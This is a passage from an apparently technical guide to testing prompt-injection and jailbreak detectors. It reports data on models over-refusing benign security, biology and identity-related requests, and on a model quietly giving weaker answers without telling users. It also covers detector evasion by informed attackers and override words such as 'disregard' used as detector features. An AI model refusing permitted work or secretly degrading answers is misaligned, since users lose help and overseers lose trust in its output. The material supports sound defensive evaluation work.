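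Ordinary technical writing is the most common cause of false alarms in injection detectors. Hashmi and colleagues sorted a sample of their detector's errors on NotInject. Technical instructions made up 30%, discussion of security or software platforms 26%, words with more than one meaning 20%, and creative writing or role-play 16%. OR-Bench is a poor test for creative writing because the model that rewrote its prompts was told not to use fictional framing, so an operator of a writing tool needs benign examples from fiction.

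Models wrongly refuse some security work because defenders have to discuss attacks. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from students defending live systems in a competition. They counted vague answers as refusals. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The models also refused more often when students said they were authorized (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Removing that statement from the same set of tasks cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%, so task difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap.

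*RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, a more recent model, refused 91.7% of trials with benign biology research prompts, with a published interval of 82% to 96%. The real uncertainty is greater, because there were only 12 such prompts, each run five times, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. Refusal rates also depended on wording, and one change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7% across all the prompts, benign and otherwise.

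For medical questions, *HealMed* (2026) found few refusals and small differences between languages. GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These refusals came from the models themselves, so an operator using a separate text screen still has to test that screen in each language it will encounter.

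Just naming a group of people can also cause a refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, a related model refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### Whether models can avoid both errors

Evidence is mixed on whether safer models must also refuse more benign requests. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing benign prompts and giving harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, while Cui and colleagues measure only whether the model refused. A model that is more likely to refuse any prompt will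 score high on both of Cui and colleagues' measures, which favors a strong correlation.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested newer models on freshly generated prompts, which the models could not have seen in training. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Benign questions answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 55.5% |
| Grok 4 | 99.6% | 68.6% |
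| Claude 4.5 | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 99.1% |

In this group, every model that answers more benign questions also gives more unsafe responses. But the trade-off doesn't always hold across the whole study, since Phi-4 did worse than Claude 4.5 on both measures, with 89.2% and 86.7%. Deniz and colleagues favored prompts on which models disagree, so these percentages don't estimate rates in ordinary traffic. All five models now have successors. An operator can still use such results to find a model or detector that is better on both measures before adjusting its threshold.

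### Responses other than refusal

A flag can trigger something less disruptive than a refusal. A false alarm then does less harm, which changes the best threshold. For example, a cascade escalates flagged requests to another check, which reduces false refusals and allows a lower threshold.

A limited answer, such as one from the less capable model that Fable falls back to, makes false alarms less disruptive for users, but it protects against attacks only if it is safe. In Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* points out that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback. The user should be able to see what triggered it, or the switch will seem arbitrary.

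Limiting an answer without telling the user makes false positives harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at its release, quietly gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, and that researchers and developers strongly criticized this. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards could target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives, because attackers can't easily probe them. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

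A clarifying question can prevent a false refusal when a request has both a harmless and a harmful reading, but it does little to stop attackers, who can lie. The results on stated authorization also suggest that a truthful answer may make some models more suspicious. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified role, is harder to fake than a claim in the prompt. Anthropic says it considers account trust signals in its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests.

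An agent working alone often has nobody to ask, and one false alarm can end a long task. If a check wrongly flags 1% of steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 26% of 30-step tasks. Mayoral-Vilches measured this kind of loss on AgentDojo. Without a guard, his agent completed 23 of 32 benign tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. With CT0's fast mode as a guard, attackers succeeded only 4 times, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With the slow mode, attackers succeeded twice and the agent completed 22 tasks. For agents, the operator should therefore set the tolerable false-alarm rate per task, and can ask the user to confirm a risky action, such as sending an email, instead of stopping the whole task.

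Human review can reduce both errors if the request can wait. The reviewer clears false alarms, which lets the operator use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. Review after the model has answered can't prevent the first harm, but it can lead to action against an account and provide labels for the next version of the detector. Human review is limited mainly by staff time. The system at the start of this section flags 5,850 of a million requests, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 195 hours. If the million requests are one day's traffic, the operator needs about 24 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time on harmless requests.

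## Testing the system before relying on it

A detector can score well in a published test because the test prompts resemble its training prompts, or because the benign prompts are too easy to tell from harmful ones. The steps below test for these faults in order, and later steps reuse the labels and data from earlier ones.

| Step | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what a positive is | A score that counts the wrong event |
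| 2. Hold out whole attack families and data sources | A detector that recognizes where a prompt came from |
| 3. Match benign prompts for length, format and topic | A detector that responds to one of these instead of the attack |
| 4. Compare with a word-count baseline | An internal check that adds nothing to the wording |
| 5. Remove each level in turn | A level that raises false alarms but catches nothing new |
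| 6. Put limits on each error rate | A claim that the sample is too small to support |
| 7. Let authorized testers attack the system | Protection that fails once attackers know the detector |

### Decide what a positive is

A test can define a positive as a harmful request, an attempted attack or a successful attack. The hidden sentence in the recruiter's CV is an attempted attack even if the model ignores it, and it is never a harmful request. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into four types: benign prompts, hard benign prompts, harmful queries and jailbreaks. An operator should label each test prompt by type, then run every attack with the checks switched off and record whether the model followed it. With both labels, the operator can calculate recall under any of the three definitions.

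The attacks that matter most are those that succeed and escape detection. Zhang and colleagues estimate their share by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. If half of 200 attacks succeed and the detector misses 40 of the 200, the estimate is 50% × 20%, or 10%. This assumes that the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often, which was not true of the attention detector that Gupta and Tembey tested. If only 5 of the 40 missed attacks succeed, the true share is 2.5%, and if 30 do, it is 15%. Directly counting the attacks that both succeed and escape detection is safer.

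### Hold out whole attack families and data sources

The usual test sets aside a random part of each dataset, so the detector has already trained on prompts with the same authors, templates and formatting. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this raises scores. He trained linear probes on residual-stream activations for 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When he held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

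This is partly because many public datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from internal features with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was also large, at 12.5 points, on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin also offers a way to find the features responsible. If feature *j* has weight *w_j* in the full classifier and *w_j*^(−*i*) when dataset *i* is left out, its retention is

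$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full classifier, but only 0.08 when a collection of company emails is left out of the training data. Its retention, the second weight divided by the first, is 0.1, so it probably detects email formatting. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap. At the same false-positive rate, the probes still did better than Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on injections and attacks on agents.

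An operator should hold out attack families as well as sources. Leaving out one dataset of role-play jailbreaks tests the detector on a new source of a known attack, while leaving out all role-play jailbreaks tests it on an unknown attack. The operator should also check where each dataset came from, because two datasets with different names can draw on the same collection, as the training and test sets of Kadali and Papalexakis did. The operator should choose attention heads and thresholds without the held-out data, since both can fail on a new kind of input.

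### Match the benign prompts

If the attacks in a test average 300 words and the benign prompts average 20, a detector can succeed by measuring length. For a document with an injection, the best benign match is the same document without the hidden instruction. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) used this approach with 973 PDFs containing injections and 973 matched benign ones. The main detector gave the injected file the higher score in every pair, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold was 95.9%, or about 80 wrong decisions.

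Both results can be true because scores vary between pairs. If the two files score 0.30 and 0.60 in one pair and 0.65 and 0.90 in another, with the attack scoring higher in each, no single threshold classifies all four files correctly.

A system that rarely flags ordinary traffic may still flag many harmless prompts that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary instructions, then applied them to such prompts from OR-Bench. A classifier on hidden states flagged 32% of them, and a defense that asks a language model to judge the request flagged 55%. Adding similar prompts to the training data reduced these rates to 27% and 26% respectively, but the hidden-state classifier's recall fell from 38% to 23%. The operator should therefore measure recall again after trying to reduce false alarms.

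### Compare with a word-count baseline

A word-count baseline classifies a prompt by the words it contains, regardless of their order. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight than common ones. A simple form multiplies a word's count in the prompt by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of prompts and *n* is the number that contain the word. In 1,000 prompts, each use of a word found in 10 of them counts for 4.6, and each use of a word found in 900 counts for 0.1. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word indicates an attack.

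*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats such a model as a lower bound on how much the wording alone reveals. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) adds an even simpler baseline, the number of characters in the prompt. If this baseline performs well, the operator has to return to the matching step.

A model that only counts words can score well on a test of harmful-input detection, which leaves little room for an internal check to show an advantage. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for a word-count model on toxicity and jailbreak data.

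It also helps to read the words that the baseline weights most heavily. In the PDF study, the word-count model scored perfectly on held-out data, but some of its strongest evidence came from words left by the process that generated the files. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the heavily weighted words included "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". Terms for overriding instructions also appeared in 22.7% of 872 hard benign prompts from outside sources. The model assigned an 85% attack probability to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. An operator can use such a list of words to predict where false alarms will occur.

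Internal checks sometimes add information. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic data as the attention probe did much worse on the evaluation datasets. This comparison is most useful on held-out sources, where neither method benefits from familiar wording.

### Why two studies of hidden states disagree

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes trained to detect malicious input learn the form of an instruction and certain trigger words rather than harmfulness. The researchers trained classifiers on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, using one benign and one malicious dataset at a time. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but naive Bayes, a simple word-count classifier, also exceeded 95% in most cases.

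The researchers then tested on new datasets, each containing only harmful or only benign prompts, so the share of prompts flagged can be calculated directly from the accuracy. The table shows results for two of the seven models. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Malicious training set | Accuracy on same data | HarmBench flagged (harmful) | AdvBench flagged (harmful) | Dolly flagged (benign) |
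|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The paper does not report AUROC for these tests, so we can't tell how much a new threshold would recover. But in the last row, the probe flagged benign prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones, so the problem isn't only that the threshold is too strict.

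To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these "cleaned" prompts to remove the typical form of the originals. The table shows the results for AdvBench.

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts flagged | Paraphrased cleaned prompts flagged |
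|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The prompts in the last two columns had harmless content, so the form of the instruction explains most of the false alarms. Trigger words also cause false alarms, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference.

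These results are strong evidence against probes trained this way, but weaker evidence against using hidden states to detect harm. The benign training prompts rarely had the form of the harmful ones, so the probes could fit the training data without distinguishing bombs from bread. When asked directly, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly. The published tests don't include paraphrases of the harmful originals, which would show whether the probes still detect harm when the wording changes. Fomin's smaller drop, with far more varied training data, suggests that better data helps, although his AUROC isn't directly comparable with the accuracy in these results.

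Liu, He and colleagues report much better results in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Their detector, Sentinel, also reads the last token's hidden state, but from five to eight layers at once. They train a small probe on every layer, discard layers whose probes respond to altered prompts in nearly the same way, and train a final classifier on the rest. They claim detection accuracy above 94% under attack.

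The two studies used very different training data. Sentinel's 1,000 harmful examples are texts generated from explicit images on the web. Its 1,000 benign examples are sentences of at most 20 words that an OpenAI model wrote about the warmth of home life. A classifier could separate the two sets by topic, tone or source without recognizing harmful requests in general.

Three of the main test sets consist of prompts for image generators, so they resemble the training data. Sentinel's accuracy on them ranged from 88.0% to 99.5%, with no false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 and the models' own judgments had no false alarms on these sets either, so the benign prompts were probably too easy.

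A fourth set, which includes tweets and synthetic text, is less similar. All six models in the comparison are about 84% accurate on it. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts are harmful and that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the benign texts. A detector that flagged every text would also be about 84% accurate.

The labels of a fifth set are in doubt. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark from Qualifire as 5,000 jailbreaks and report that probes on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91.1% of them. Fomin lists only 40% of the same benchmark as malicious. If Fomin is right and Liu and colleagues used the whole benchmark, the probes must have flagged at least 85% of the 3,000 benign prompts.

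Differences in data and labels can therefore account for most of the disagreement. When Sentinel's test data differ from its training data, its false alarms resemble those that Wang and colleagues found. Using several layers may still help, since Wang and colleagues tested layers only one at a time. A fair comparison would train both designs on the same varied data and test them on held-out sources, including cleaned prompts.

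### Remove each level in turn

An operator can measure what each level contributes by running every level on every test prompt, even after another level has flagged it, and recording which levels flag it. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) did this for a proposed government chatbot, testing four of the design's seven levels. None of the four examines attention, but the counting method works for any kind of check. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published shares of 716 attacks.

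| What caught the attack | Share | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching only | 1.1% | 8 |
| Semantic classifier only | 43.6% | 312 |
| Conversation risk score only | 0.3% | 2 |
| Anomaly detector only | 0.1% | 1 |
| Two or more levels | 27.8% | 199 |
| No level | 27.1% | 194 |

The semantic classifier compares a message's meaning with example sentences about hacking and other attacks. On this mix of attacks, it appears to be the only level that matters much. The conversation risk score might matter more on a different mix, because it is designed to catch attacks that build up over several turns, and 516 of the 716 attacks are single messages from public benchmarks.

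Counting only the attacks that one level alone catches can also understate the value of levels that overlap. On 70 gradual multi-turn attacks, the semantic classifier missed 16, the risk score caught all 70, and the anomaly detector caught 69. Removing either the risk score or the anomaly detector would let at most one attack through, but removing both would let 16 through. The operator should therefore test the system with pairs of levels removed, as well as single levels.

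It is also useful to count the false alarms that only one level raises. The anomaly detector flagged 16 of 150 benign conversations, and the published totals imply that it alone flagged at least 15 of them. In this test, it added one detected attack and at least 15 false alarms. The risk score flagged only one benign conversation, so it would be the better level to keep.

After removing a level, the operator has to run the remaining system again. Patil's risk score and anomaly detector both use the semantic classifier's similarity scores. Removing that classifier would take away some of their input, so detection would probably fall by more than 43.6 percentage points.

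These figures come from a simulation with simplified versions of the levels. Patil wrote 200 of the 716 attacks, including all the multi-turn ones, and 170 of the 720 benign cases. The anomaly detector's baseline for normal behavior comes from the same 150 benign conversations used to measure its false alarms, so its false alarm rate on new conversations could be higher. The system also detected 70.0% of the prompts that Patil wrote in the style of a benchmark, but only 47.0% of those from the real benchmark, JailbreakBench.

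CivicShield's comparison table lists 72.9% detection with a 2.9% false-positive rate, but the first figure includes every flag and the second includes only blocked requests. Detection and false-positive rates are 72.9% and 13.8% for all flags, and 29.3% and 2.9% for blocks alone. Patil also counts 450 XSTest prompts as safe, but the full set has 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe. If the test used the full set, some correct flags were counted as false alarms, and the reported block rate of zero means the system let all 200 unsafe prompts through.

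### What a test without errors allows

If a system misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest miss rate still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses none of 300 attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 attacks without a miss. Similarly, showing that the false refusal rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 benign requests without a refusal.

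The upper limit on the miss rate for the whole test doesn't apply to each family of attacks. If the 300 attacks come from ten families of 30, a perfect result still allows a miss rate of up to about 9.5% in any one family. CivicShield caught all 40 attacks of one multi-turn type, but the published 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on that type runs from 91% to 100%.

Related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones. If each template supplies *m* prompts and their outcomes have a correlation *ρ*, the sample is worth roughly

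$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 300 prompts, ten per template and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 55, which allows a miss rate of about 5%.

For AUROC and other statistics without a simple formula for a confidence interval, an operator can use the bootstrap. The study of distilled models, for example, resamples its 2,474 test prompts with replacement 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 950 results. If prompts share templates, the operator should resample whole templates rather than individual prompts. The bootstrap can't set an upper limit on the miss rate when the test has no misses, because every new sample will also have none.

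None of these limits covers attacks that differ from those in the test. They also stop applying when the guarded model changes, so the operator should repeat the tests after each update.

### Let authorized testers attack the system

Zhang and colleagues found that detectors tied to a fixed layer or direction can weaken against attackers who know the detector. Using several layers doesn't remove the risk. When Liu and colleagues tested Sentinel against an informed attacker, up to 58% of attacks succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of more than 94% accuracy in such conditions. Patil cites a study in which informed attackers defeated twelve defenses with success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

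The final step is authorized red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system with its owner's permission. The owner should agree on the scope in writing and provide an isolated copy with no real user data or working connections to outside services. Some testers should know the design and thresholds, and others should have only ordinary user access. Comparing the two groups' results shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

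Before testing starts, the operator should define what counts as a finding and how severe it is. Otherwise a vague answer to a harmful question could count as a failure in one report and a success in another. The public report can then give effort and results without describing any technique:

- the version of the system and the access that testers had
- the number of testers, hours and attempts
- the number of distinct findings at each level of severity
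- the time to the first serious finding
- the number of findings that the operator fixed and tested again.

Anthropic's counts of findings and attempts are one example of this format. The details of each successful attack belong in a restricted report for the people who will fix the weakness it exposed.

The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to these attempts, because testers learn from each failure and change their approach. If nobody finds a serious weakness in 200 hours, the result shows only that these testers, with this access, would need more than 200 hours to find one. After a fix, the same testers should try again, and the operator should rerun the benign prompts to check that the fix hasn't increased false refusals.
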